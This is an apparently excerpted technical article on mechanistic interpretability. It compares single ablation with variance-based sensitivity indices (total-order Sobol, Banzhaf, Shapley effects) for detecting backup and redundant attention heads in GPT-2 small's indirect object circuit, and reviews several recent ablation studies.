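| OR pair that needs C | A or B | 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| | C | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| XOR pair | A or B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Counterweight | main | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| | opponent | −0.7 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
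| Idle backup | main | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| | backup | 0 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

In the model Y = c(a + b − ab), where A and B are an OR pair that needs C, noising and denoising both give A and B a score of zero. A or B affects the output only when C is present and the other member of the pair is absent, but random masks do produce this state. At p = 0.5, it occurs for each member in a quarter of masks, and each gets a total-order index of 0.27.

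In the XOR pair, the answer is right when exactly one of the two components is present. Ablating A lowers the score by 1 if B is missing and raises it by 1 if B is present. These effects cancel exactly only at p = 0.5, where the first-order index is 0. The total-order index is 1 there because it squares the effects before averaging them. Single ablation also detects this pair, since removing either component from the intact model corrects the answer.

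By contrast, in the earlier toy model f = z₁(1 − 0.7z₂), the second component (z₂) opposes the main one (z₁) even when nothing is ablated. Ablating the main component lowers the score by 0.3 when the opponent is present and by 1 when it is missing. At p = 0.5, the mean squared effect is (0.09 + 1)/2 = 0.545 and the variance of f is about 0.167, so the main component's total-order index is S_T = 0.25 × 0.545 / 0.167 = 0.82.

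The 0.3 is a change in score and the 0.82 is a share of variance, so comparing the rankings is more informative than comparing the values directly. Single ablation ranks the opponent first, with an effect of 0.7 against 0.3 for the main component. The total-order index at p = 0.5 ranks the main component first, with 0.82 against 0.37 for the opponent. At p = 0.9 the opponent is first again, because it is usually present and so usually hides most of the main component's contribution.

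### When is the first-order index enough?

Single ablation gives both members of an OR pair a zero. Even the first-order index, which leaves out interactions, gives each of them 0.33 at p = 0.5, or 0.14 with a third component adding to the score. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ablating components jointly and averaging the results, though counting interactions adds to it. A researcher who draws masks at random and compares the average score with and without each component would already find such a pair.

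The total-order and first-order indices rank components in the same order when the output is either right or wrong and ablation never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Every effect d is then 0 or 1, so d² = d. The total-order index is therefore proportional to the probability that ablating the component changes the answer, and the first-order index is proportional to the square of that probability.

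The choice of index matters more for a graded measure such as the logit difference. At p = 0.9, suppose one component always adds 0.1 to the score, while another, a member of an OR pair, adds 1 only in the tenth of masks where its partner is missing. Both have an average effect of 0.1, so they have the same first-order index. Their mean squared effects are 0.01 and 0.1, so the backup's total-order index is ten times larger. Squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects, so when the masks keep most components, the total-order index can distinguish a backup from a component with a small, steady effect, while the first-order index cannot.

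The other reason to prefer the total-order index is that effects of opposite sign don't cancel in it. XOR is an extreme case of cancellation that a trained model is unlikely to contain in pure form, but milder versions exist. For example, the effect of head 11.2 in GPT-2 small went from −0.36 to 0.24 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. The average effect over those two states is −0.06, which looks negligible, but the mean squared effect is 0.094, about 26 times the square of the average.

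Averaging over masks does little to reveal a backup head if the masks rarely remove the heads it backs up. Head 10.2 is a more typical backup. The same researchers measured its effect as 0.31 with all three name movers missing and 0.05 with none missing. As a simplification, we can assume the effect is 0.05 unless all three are missing. At p = 0.5, all three are missing in one mask out of eight, and the mean squared effect is nearly six times what single ablation would suggest. At p = 0.9, they are missing in one mask out of a thousand, and the mean squared effect is only about 4% higher than single ablation would suggest.

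Ablating more components doesn't always reveal a backup, because the backup may need inputs from other heads. Suppose a backup has an effect only when k components are present and m others are missing. If random masks keep each component independently with probability p, they produce that state with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ, which is largest at p = k/(k + m). A backup that needs three components present and nine missing is most likely to have an effect at p = 0.25, but even then only in about one mask in 850. The best p differs between backups, so one that scores near zero at p = 0.5 may score higher at another value.

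### Influence, Banzhaf values and Shapley effects

Computer science has studied the same quantities under the name "influence." The influence of a variable on a yes-or-no function is the chance that flipping the variable changes the result when all the variables are random. O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021) extends this to functions with real-valued outputs by using a mean squared effect. At p = 0.5, this version equals pq · E[d²], the total-order index before division by the variance. For other keep probabilities, *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) defines influence with an extra factor of 4p(1 − p), which matches the pq in the mask formula when the two outputs are coded as −1 and 1.

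O'Donnell's examples show how redundancy reduces influence. If any one of n variables is enough to make the result true, each variable has an influence of 2¹⁻ⁿ, because it matters only when all the others are false. The influence is 1/2 with two variables, 1/8 with four and 1/512 with ten. In a parity function, which generalises XOR to n variables, flipping any variable changes the result, so each has an influence of 1.

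The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, is a member's average contribution to a group's result over all combinations of the other members, with each combination weighted equally. If the members are components, this is E[d] at p = 0.5, so the first-order index there is the squared Banzhaf value divided by four times the variance.

A similar relation holds for interactions. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol’ indices and interactive criteria*, proved that each term of the variance decomposition is the square of a Banzhaf interaction value, multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the group. Their variables can take any value from 0 to 1. With masks that only keep or ablate, the constant is simpler, and the variance term for a pair is the squared interaction divided by 16. The OR pair has an interaction of −1, which gives the 1/16 found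 earlier. An AND pair has an interaction of +1, which also gives 1/16 because squaring removes the sign.

Song, Nelson and Staum point out in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that neither first-order nor total-order indices necessarily add up to the total variance. In the OR pair at p = 0.5, the first-order indices add up to 2/3 because they leave out the interaction, and the total-order indices add up to 4/3 because they count it twice. Shapley effects split each interaction's variance equally among the components involved. Each component of the pair gets its own 1/3 plus half of the interaction's 1/3, which is 1/2, so the two effects add up to 1.

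Art Owen showed in 2014 that, for independent factors, a factor's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total-order indices. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, derive this from how Shapley effects split the variance. Each factor gets all of its own term, as in the first-order index, plus a fraction of each interaction that the total-order index counts in full. Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, notes that this ordering fails when the factors are dependent.

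Shapley effects are useful for explaining a result, but less so for finding missing parts, because they split shared variance among components. If a component acts only within a group of ten, its Shapley effect is a tenth of that group's variance, while its total-order index includes all of it. The total-order index is therefore the safer guide for someone worried about leaving something out. A zero means the same for both measures, since a Shapley effect is zero only if the total-order index is too.

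A Shapley effect also differs from the Shapley values that researchers often use to explain a model's predictions. Shapley effects divide up the variance of the output, while those Shapley values divide up an individual prediction (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024). A third version divides the model's performance among its components, averaging each component's effect over groups of every size. For yes-or-no functions in which adding a component never hurts, *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025) describes this Shapley value as a component's average influence over all values of p. The Banzhaf value is the component's influence at p = 0.5. In the OR pair, the chance that a component matters is q, and averaging q from 0 to 1 gives each component a Shapley value of 1/2.

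The sum of the total-order indices, which Owen calls the mean dimension, is the average number of factors in the terms of the decomposition, weighted by the variance each term explains. A value of 1 means that the components' effects add up and single ablations reveal all of them. The OR pair has a value of 1.33 at p = 0.5, and the XOR pair has a value of 2. A function with many factors can still have only weak interactions. Owen describes one with 500 inputs and a mean dimension of about 1.005.

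### What does a high index leave open?

A high total-order index shows that a component matters in some of the sampled states, but not whether it helps or hurts. In the last two models in the table, the opponent and the idle backup have the same indices at p = 0.5 (first-order 0.18, total-order 0.37), and the two main components also match each other. At p = 0.9, the opponent's total-order index rises to 0.76 and the backup's falls to 0.26, because the opponent acts when the main component is present and the backup acts when it is missing.

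A researcher can recover the direction from the same kind of runs by recording the signed average effect, which is −0.35 for the opponent and 0.35 for the backup at p = 0.5. This average can still mislead for a component like head 11.2, which hurts in one state and helps in another, so the researcher would have to look separately at masks with and without its suspected partners.

The index does not identify those partners either. It adds up all of a component's interactions, so a head with one strong partner can have the same score as a head with twenty weak ones. Owen describes a measure for this purpose called superset importance, which adds up every variance term that includes a chosen group. For a pair of components i and j under random masks, it comes to

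p²q² · E[(change in dᵢ when j goes from ablated to kept)²].

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, but a researcher who already suspects one head needs to test only the 143 pairs that include it. In the OR pair that needs C, both B and C interact with A. B can replace A, while C has to be present for A to have any effect. The average interaction with A is negative for B and positive for C, so its sign distinguishes the two.

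A high index also doesn't mean that the component is specific to the task. In that same model, C has a total-order index of 0.80 at p = 0.5, the highest of the three. C could be a head that picks out the right name, or it could be a component that every later layer needs to process text at all, as the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small may be. Random masks make this problem worse than single ablation does, because general-purpose components interact with almost everything. Running the same masks on unrelated tasks would help separate the two cases. A component that scores high on all of them probably supports the model as a whole, although it might still have a specific role in the task being studied.

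### When can a circuit leave a component out?

Modellers often use the total-order index to decide which factors they can stop varying, which they call factor fixing. Owen presents a flood model with eight factors, including the river's peak flow, the height of the dyke and the length of the river stretch. The length varied only from 4,990 to 5,010 metres and had a total-order index below one in a million, so a modeller can fix it at any value in that range and barely change the model's output. A tiny first-order index would not justify this, because the factor might still matter in combination with others.

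Sobol’, Tarantola and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis*, worked out how much error fixing a factor introduces. They measured the error as the mean squared difference between the full function and the version with the factor fixed, divided by the full function's variance. The error is at least S_T whatever value the modeller chooses, and the expected error is 2S_T if the modeller picks the value at random.

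Leaving a component out of a circuit fixes it in the ablated state. Fixing it there causes an error only for masks that would have kept the component, which happens with probability p. The error is therefore

p · E[d²] / Var(f) = S_T / q.

The error from permanently ablating a component, as a fraction of the variance, is 2S_T at p = 0.5 but 10S_T at p = 0.9. In the OR pair plus C, a member of the pair has a total-order index of only 0.09 at p = 0.9, but permanently ablating it causes an error equal to 90% of the variance. A researcher who keeps most components therefore needs a much lower cutoff for ignoring a component.

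Only a total-order index near zero justifies leaving a component out; a small single-ablation score or first-order index is not enough. If the index is exactly zero, the component makes no difference to f under any mask, because every mask has some chance of occurring when p is between 0 and 1. An estimate from a finite number of runs can't quite establish that the index is exactly zero, and small values need careful interpretation.

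Circuits leave out many components at once, and total-order indices have an advantage over single-ablation scores because they limit the combined effect of the omitted components. The share of variance involving any member of a group cannot exceed the sum of the members' total-order indices, because every term in that share is counted in at least one member's index. If each of the 118 heads outside the indirect object circuit had an index of 0.001, together they could account for at most 11.8% of the variance. The true figure may be close to the sum or much lower. In a test function with eight factors, Sobol' and colleagues found a joint index of 0.011 for the five least important factors, the largest of which had an index of 0.010 on its own.

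But this limit applies to variance over random masks, and a circuit is one particular mask. Suppose that ten components can each supply the answer and an eleventh independently adds 1 to the score. At p = 0.5, all ten are missing in only one mask out of 1,024. Each has a total-order index of about 0.002, and the group's joint index is 0.004. A researcher following the usual rule might discard all ten, but that would lower the score by 1 in nearly every mask, a squared error about four times the variance. The guarantee of 2S_T doesn't prevent this because it is an average over random settings of the group, and ablating all ten is a very rare one.

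The ordinary faithfulness test would expose the mistake by showing that part of the score has gone. Repeating the analysis with fewer components present would also expose it. At a keep probability of p = 0.1, each of the ten is often the only one left, and its total-order index rises from 0.002 to 0.11. If the researcher had discarded nine of the ten and kept one, the circuit would pass the faithfulness test, because the remaining component can supply the answer alone. The circuit would still be incomplete, and only the analysis at the lower keep probability would identify the other nine.

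## What have Sobol-style and exhaustive ablation experiments on language models found?

No published study seems to have computed total-order indices over joint ablations of a language model's heads or layers. The nearest match, *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), uses a matrix factorisation to extract concepts from the language model RoBERTa, then masks those concepts and ranks them by their total-order indices. Such a concept can be spread over many components, so a high index doesn't identify any particular head or layer.

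So far, experiments on heads and layers have either computed a Sobol-style index while changing one component at a time, or ablated several components together and summarised the results another way.

### Swapping in an output from another prompt

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) comes closest to computing the Sobol index itself. Its method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, treats each layer's attention heads as one group and its MLP as another, which gives 24 groups in GPT-2 small. The method changes one group's output at a time, always at the last token. It uses either zero ablation or a swap, which is resample ablation with a specially chosen prompt, called the donor.

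To choose a donor, they find the ten prompts most similar to the original in logit difference and in the size of each layer's direct effect, and take one of those. The aim is to give later layers the kind of input they normally receive. If Y is the logit difference on the undisturbed prompt, the two indices are

swap index = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

zero index = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y)).

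The averages and the variance are taken over prompts. An index of 0.18 means that the typical change is about 0.6 standard deviations of the ordinary logit difference. Guo and colleagues then subtract the zero index from the swap index. A positive result means that wrong information does more damage than no information, which they interpret as a sign that the group carries prompt-specific content. A negative result means that later layers depend on some normal output from the group, largely regardless of its content.

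The experiments used 500 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks on GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The tasks were factual recall, indirect object identification and induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. The main result is that the swap index ranked the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small 1st of the 24 groups on factual recall, with 0.181 against 0.044 for the attention group in layer 9. Zero ablation ranked the same layer 9th, direct effects ranked it 11th, and a gradient method called AtP* ranked it 13th. In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the donor was "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The swap moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions.

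The layer's swap index was 0.214 when the donor differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when the two prompts shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation, such as being a citizen of somewhere. So the layer mainly carries information about which relation the prompt asks for. The attention group in layer 9 showed the reverse pattern, with its index falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same.

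The swap probably explains less of the new ranking than the comparison suggests. The first MLP layer also ranks first under zero ablation if the researcher squares the effects before averaging them, and under a squared index based on mean ablation. For zero ablation, this follows from the reported figures. The layer's swap index is 2.31 times its zero index, which puts the zero index at about 0.078. Every other group's zero index is at most about 0.051, because the second-highest swap index is 0.044 and no group's zero index exceeds its swap index by more than 0.007.

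The zero-ablation ranking that put the layer 9th seems to have averaged the signed changes in logit difference instead. If so, removing the layer lowers the logit difference on some prompts and raises it on others, and these changes offset each other in the average. A measure that ignores sign avoids this, as squaring does in a total-order index, except that here the effects vary across prompts rather than masks.

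A swap can also score higher than a deletion because it adds an unrelated signal as well as removing the right one. If a component's output varies around zero and affects the answer linearly, this doubles the mean squared change. In the paper's mathematical model, the swap index is at most twice the zero index, apart from error terms. The ratio for Qwen's first MLP layer was 5.37, so either the error terms are large there or the mathematical model doesn't fit.

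In one test, Guo and colleagues ablated groups jointly. They kept only the top-ranked groups, zero-ablated all the others at the last token, and checked whether GPT-2 small still preferred the right answer to a wrong one. The full model preferred the right answer on 91.2% of prompts. The table gives the accuracy, with the share of the original logit difference in brackets.

| Groups kept | Swap ranking | Zero-ablation ranking | Random groups |
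|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% (78.5%) | 57.4% (26.4%) | 59.5% (26.7%) |
| 4 | 75.4% (50.2%) | 78.0% (44.9%) | 63.1% (35.6%) |
| 8 | 81.6% (76.4%) | 81.4% (63.6%) | 67.7% (40.0%) |

With two groups, the swap ranking was clearly more accurate than the zero-ablation ranking, but the latter was a weak baseline because its pair did slightly worse than random pairs. With four groups, the zero-ablation ranking was more accurate, and with eight, the accuracies were nearly equal.

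The swap ranking retained 78.5% of the logit difference with two groups but only 50.2% with four, so the two extra groups made the damaged model worse. Guo and colleagues note that a larger set can still lack an essential early group, such as the first attention layer. But the smaller set lacked that layer too, so the drop must come from how the extra groups behave when most of the model is missing, which an index measured in the intact model does not capture.

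### Would the swap index expose a backup?

The swap index and the mask formula, pq · E[d²] / Var(f), both average a squared effect. The mask formula averages over states of the other components, while the swap index averages over prompts and lets all the other components respond to the swap. If a later head fully compensates for the swap, Y_swap equals Y and the swap index is zero.

The backup would also score near zero. While the main heads are working, it contributes little on either the original prompt or the donor, so swapping one output for the other changes little.

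Swaps can still expose some components that deletion would miss. A name mover given a donor's output writes the donor's name, and a backup that restores "Mary" may not cancel it. Treating a layer's heads as one group also helps. On the indirect object task, the layer 9 attention group had the largest difference between the two indices, 0.446. This group contains name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and swapping them together prevents either from compensating for the other. But name mover 10.0 and the backups in layers 10 and 11 could still respond.

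In one follow-up experiment on factual recall, Guo and colleagues controlled for the response of later layers. They swapped the first MLP layer's output while holding the late attention and MLP outputs at their ordinary values. Holding those outputs fixed removed 82% of the mean squared damage caused by the swap. This suggests that the late layers were, on balance, passing the damage on, because holding them fixed would have increased it if they had mostly been compensating. Some of them may still have compensated. The same experiment on a name mover would test compensation more directly.

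The paper also proves a bound on the distance between the swap index and an ideal total-order index. In the ideal version, each group's output is a separate random draw, as if the first MLP layer were processing one prompt and the attention heads in layer 9 another. The bound is

|swap index − ideal index| ≤ (16Bε_int + 3ε_dep) / v₀.

Here B is the output's maximum magnitude, and v₀ is a lower bound on the output's variance in the ideal version. ε_int measures how far a real swap departs from an exact redraw of one group's output. ε_dep measures the error from treating the groups as independent when their outputs all come from the same prompt. Better donors reduce ε_int but not ε_dep.

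This is a weak guarantee for a transformer, where each layer computes its output from earlier ones. The theorem allows ε_dep to be as large as half of v₀. At that point it guarantees only that the two indices differ by at most 1.5, although the ideal index can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.05 requires ε_dep to be under 1.7% of v₀, even with perfect swaps. Guo and colleagues checked the bound on a small simulated network in which they could control both errors.

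Even a perfect match with the ideal index would not settle the question about backups. That index treats the groups' outputs as the inputs to the analysis, so no group can respond to a change in another, and the logits depend on the sum of those outputs, apart from the final LayerNorm. The index would detect a name mover whose loss later heads usually compensate for, because the name mover's contribution to the sum varies, but it would miss an idle backup, whose output hardly varies in ordinary runs. Random masks avoid this problem because the remaining heads recompute their outputs when others are removed.

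A true total-order index lies between 0 and 1, so an estimate above 1 means that something has gone wrong. The swap may have produced activations unlike any the model normally computes, or the sample may be too small. The estimate exceeds 1 when the typical change in the logit difference is more than about 1.4 times its standard deviation.

In GPT-2 small, the flag appeared for 3 of the 72 combinations of group and task, all in the first layer and none on factual recall. One was the first MLP layer on induction, where a swap moved the correct word from rank 1 to rank 3,408. The flag protects only against overestimates. It misses a component with a perfect backup, because the component's index is near 0 and looks normal.

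### All the combinations within one layer

Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, jointly ablated heads, one layer at a time, in much larger models: Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped heads that share the same keys and values, so each layer had eight groups and 256 possible masks. To ablate a group, they made its attention weights nearly equal across all tokens. They scored each mask by the log odds of the correct answer.

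From these scores they calculated Harsanyi dividends, a measure from cooperative game theory. A set's dividend is the part of its score that its smaller subsets don't account for. If v(T) is the score when only the groups in T are intact, the dividend of a set S is

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a pair this comes to v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), which is the familiar interaction term, measured while every other group in the layer is ablated.

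A few sets had large positive dividends, most had dividends near zero, and some had negative ones. Qu and colleagues interpret a positive dividend as cooperation and a negative one as competition. That interpretation fails when components are redundant. In the OR pair, each component has a dividend of 1 and the pair has −1, even though neither component works against the other. With three interchangeable components, the score is

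a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc,

so each pair has a dividend of −1 and the set of three has +1. The +1 is a correction for having subtracted the overlaps too many times, and has nothing to do with cooperation. Some of the negative dividends in Llama could therefore come from components that duplicate each other.

They also used the dividends to choose which attention heads to adjust. In each layer, they left the heads in the set with the largest dividend unchanged and reduced unusually strong attention to particular tokens in the other heads. Llama's average accuracy on eight text classification tasks rose from 66.5% to 77.0%. On multiple-choice tasks, adjusting all the heads made the model worse than the original. This is decent evidence that the heads left unchanged matter, but scoring each head separately might have picked out the same ones.

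The dividends are enough to compute an exact total-order index. The effect of component i when the set C is also present is the sum of the dividends of all sets that include i and lie within C ∪ {i}. Putting these effects into the mask formula would give an index for each of the eight groups at any keep probability. Qu and colleagues didn't compute these indices, and they would cover only part of the problem, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. Such heads can duplicate one another but can't respond to one another's absence. In the indirect object circuit, the responses come largely from later layers, which this design leaves intact.

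### All 1,024 masks of ten heads

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) jointly ablated ten heads across layers of GPT-2 small. The heads came from the indirect object circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one induction, one duplicate-token and one previous-token head. They ran all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks with mean ablation, using 30 prompts for each of five random seeds.

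The experiment apparently left the other 134 heads intact, including all eight backup name movers and both negative name movers. So it measured interactions among the ten heads while the heads best known for compensating for ablations could still do so.

The Stochastic Hi-Fi method measures how a head's effect on the logit difference changes across the 512 states of the other nine heads. "Redundancy" is the head's effect when the other nine are all ablated minus its lowest effect, and "synergy" is its highest effect minus its effect when the other nine are all ablated. The table gives averages over the five seeds.

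| Head | Role | Lowest effect | Other nine ablated | Highest effect | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.652 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 0.457 | 1.130 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
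| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 0.422 | 1.270 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.156 | 0.320 | 1.116 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0.441 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Six of the ten heads had a positive effect whatever the state of the other nine. One of those states is the intact model, so an ordinary single ablation would have found all six, with an effect of at least 0.135 each. Only the name movers and the previous-token head had effects that could disappear or change sign, and the previous-token head's negative effects were tiny. In this sample, then, single ablation risks missing important heads mostly at the end of the circuit, where earlier studies found the backups.

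Aghilar and colleagues emphasise heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, which they describe as nearly invisible to first-order patching because their scores with the other nine heads ablated are −0.235, −0.052 and −0.020, although their highest effects are much larger. But this "first-order" score measures the effect of restoring one head after ablating all ten, whereas ordinary single ablation removes one head from the intact model. The two methods can give different results for the same reason that denoising and noising do.

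Name movers rely on the S-inhibition heads to direct their attention, so restoring a name mover alone should have little effect, but removing it from the intact model could still have a large one. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between its score and activation patching, but acknowledges that this is true by definition, since the two are the same calculation.

Adding back head 9.6, the strangest case, lowers the logit difference by as much as 1.214 and never raises it by more than 0.191. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to 9.6 acting as a backup or "anti-name-mover", whose removal helps while the primary name movers are intact. However, Wang and colleagues classified 9.6 as a primary name mover. Alternatively, 9.6 may copy "John" as readily as "Mary" without the S-inhibition heads. Knowing which mask produced the lowest effect would help decide between these explanations.

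The paper's text and tables disagree about pairs of heads. For each pair, synergy is now the largest positive interaction in any state of the other eight heads, and redundancy is the size of the largest negative one. The text describes pairs within the name-mover and S-inhibition roles as redundancy-dominated, but the table shows the opposite, with a mean synergy of 0.272 against a mean redundancy of 0.165 for name movers, and 0.200 against 0.039 for S-inhibition heads. The text also gives 0.193 as the highest net synergy of any pair, although the four pairs of an induction head with an S-inhibition head average 0.380. I would trust the tables over the text, but the raw scores would be more reliable than either.

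The duplicate-token head 3.0 and the induction head 5.5 are the most clearly redundant pair, with a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy in any state. Both pass later heads the information that "John" has appeared twice, so they can substitute for each other, but only partially, since each still helps in all 512 states.

Aghilar and colleagues also ran the method on 26 heads. Here, with head 10.10 counted as a fourth name mover, the name-mover pairs were narrowly redundancy-dominated, at 0.236 against 0.203. The effect of the negative name mover 10.7 ranged from −2.016 to 1.782, though these extremes presumably come from a sample, since 26 heads have too many masks to run in full. The range agrees with the earlier finding that 10.7 goes from hurting the task to helping it once the name movers are missing.

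The scores depend heavily on which heads are chosen. When added back alone, head 9.9 had an effect of −0.052 in the ten-head experiment and −0.525 in the larger one. The list of 26 heads also differs from the published circuit. It omits head 10.2, one of the clearest backups in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements.

### From extremes to total-order indices

A head's total-order index depends on how often each effect occurs, so its lowest and highest effects aren't enough to determine it. At p = 0.5, the 512 states of the other nine heads are equally likely, and the three effects reported for head 9.6 cover only three of them. If its effect were zero in the other 509, its mean squared effect would be about 0.003. If it were close to the lowest value in all of them, the mean would be about 1.47. The reported effects are therefore not enough to tell whether 9.6 does harm under only a few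 of these masks or under most of them. The range is narrower for head 7.9, whose effect always lies between 0.366 and 1.130, so its mean squared effect is between 0.13 and 1.28.

The 1,024 mask scores would give the exact answer. For each head, a researcher would pair each mask that keeps the head with the otherwise identical mask that removes it, square each pair's difference in score, average the 512 squares, and put that average into the mask formula with p = 0.5. For other values of p, the same scores can be used with different weights.

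Aghilar and colleagues stored the scores during their main run and released output files for each seed, but it's unclear from their description whether the files include the individual mask scores. If they do, anyone could calculate exact total-order indices for these ten heads without running the model. Otherwise, repeating the experiment should be easy, since it took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

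The paper's theoretical argument doesn't rule out using the index this way. The paper proves that when an answer depends on the XOR of three inputs, standard interaction scores for pairs either vanish or spread the three-way effect over the pairs. A total-order index does neither, and gives each of the three inputs a value of 1 at p = 0.5. The paper also classes Sobol's decomposition as observational, meaning it describes variation in existing data instead of the results of interventions. That description doesn't fit random masks, because the researcher sets them. The paper's broader criticism does apply, because squaring removes the sign that distinguishes redundancy from cooperation.

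Exact indices for these ten heads would still reveal little about backups, because none of the ten is a backup. Another experiment could replace the S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads with five backups and the two negative name movers, which would again make ten heads and 1,024 masks. If the five included head 10.2, a known backup, the experiment would show whether a total-order index ranks that head higher than single ablation does.

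## Can other tests find compensating components?

Several tests for compensation don't use variance indices. In some, researchers remove components they have already found and look for whatever takes over, while others don't require any known components. Knowing which components to remove makes their backups much easier to find, but limits the search to those backups.

### Starting from known components

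The most direct test is CoAx, which Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe. The researcher supplies a set S of components that are known to matter, and then:

1. ablates every other component alone and records how the logits change;
2. ablates all of S together;
3. keeps S ablated, ablates every other component again, and records the further change;
4. ranks the components by how much their effect grew.

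If z(X) is the model's logits after ablating the set X, the score of component u is

growth(u) = size[z(S) − z(S ∪ u)] − size[z(∅) − z(u)].

"Size" is the variance of the logit changes across all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over prompts. In the OR pair with S = {A}, ablating B changes nothing while A is intact but breaks the answer once A is ablated, so B gets a high score. Like the total-order index, CoAx compares a component's squared effects in different states of the other components. CoAx uses two chosen states, while the index averages over many random ones.

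Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S. Scoring the other 141 heads took 283 runs over a set of 96 prompts. CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Single ablation reached 60.3%, and the best gradient score from the intact model reached 66.5%. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without the subtraction, reached only 75.8%, because heads that matter even when the name movers are intact then also rank near the top.

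Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, which makes the 94.1% figure less impressive. The CoAx ranking puts four of them in its top eight and about six in its top 20. Single ablation puts none in its top 20. A variant that divides the later effect by the earlier one puts all eight in the top 20, but the ratio is unstable for heads whose earlier effect is close to zero.

Some apparent misses may be due to problems with the labels, since three of the eight labelled backups hardly changed in importance in later measurements. A simple measure of resemblance, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the final position, also scores 96% on these labels without any ablation. To avoid relying on the published labels, Gong and colleagues built a second list of five dormant heads using only measurements of the intact model. CoAx scored 98.3% on that list and single ablation 44.4%, although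 three of the five heads are also on the original list.

CoAx depends heavily on the supplied set. Gong and colleagues tested 5,000 random triples of heads and picked the 16 triples whose removal was most like removing the name movers, based on the damage done, the size of the output change and the heads' depth in the model. With these triples as S, the score fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. Adding irrelevant heads to the right set lowered the score gradually, to 92% with one and 74% with four. Leaving out some of the right heads did no harm, since a single name mover was enough for 94%.

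That tolerance won't hold for every circuit. Suppose A, B and C can each supply the answer. With S = {A}, ablating B still changes nothing because C is intact, and ablating C changes nothing because B is intact, so neither effect grows. CoAx would find C only if the researcher had already put both A and B in S. One name mover is enough in GPT-2 small because its backups respond to a partial loss. There is also little sign that larger combinations matter much there, since summing each head's pairwise interactions with the name movers gives 92.7%, nearly the full score.

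Another experiment by Gong and colleagues helps show whether backups switch on or respond in proportion. They weakened all three name movers together in steps of 25% and measured how much further the logit difference fell, on average, when they ablated a backup. This further drop rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The result favours the constant-gain account, though an average over eight heads could hide one that switches abruptly.

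Ranking by growth also puts one important kind of compensating component at the bottom. When the main component is removed, an opponent can compensate by no longer opposing, which makes its own effect smaller. Head 10.7, the largest source of compensation in this circuit, behaves this way, so CoAx would probably rank it very low. Heads that need S to work also rank at the bottom, so checking both ends of the ranking would not be enough to identify opponents.

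Evidence from other models is weaker because nobody has labelled their backup heads. In eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four main induction heads together with the ten heads that CoAx ranked highest. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four heads and ten random ones. But in three of the models, removing ten heads chosen by single ablation did more damage than removing the CoAx ten, and a gradient method did slightly better than CoAx on average. A method can do well in this experiment by finding any heads that matter for induction, whether or not they were hidden.

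### Removing the same heads from circuit and model

The completeness test from the 2022 indirect object study starts with a whole proposed circuit C and compares it with the full model M after the researcher ablates the same subset K of its heads in both. The gap is

F(M \ K) − F(C \ K).

Everything outside the circuit is present in the first term and ablated in the second, while the circuit itself is in the same state in both. The gap is therefore the joint effect of all the outside components, measured with K missing. Call it d_out. If the researcher draws K at random, putting each circuit head in it with probability q, then

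pq · E[d_out²] / Var(f)

is exactly a total-order index, with everything outside the circuit treated as one factor that is either all present or all ablated. The completeness test was in this sense already a global check, except that Wang and colleagues looked at individual gaps and searched for the largest instead of averaging their squares.

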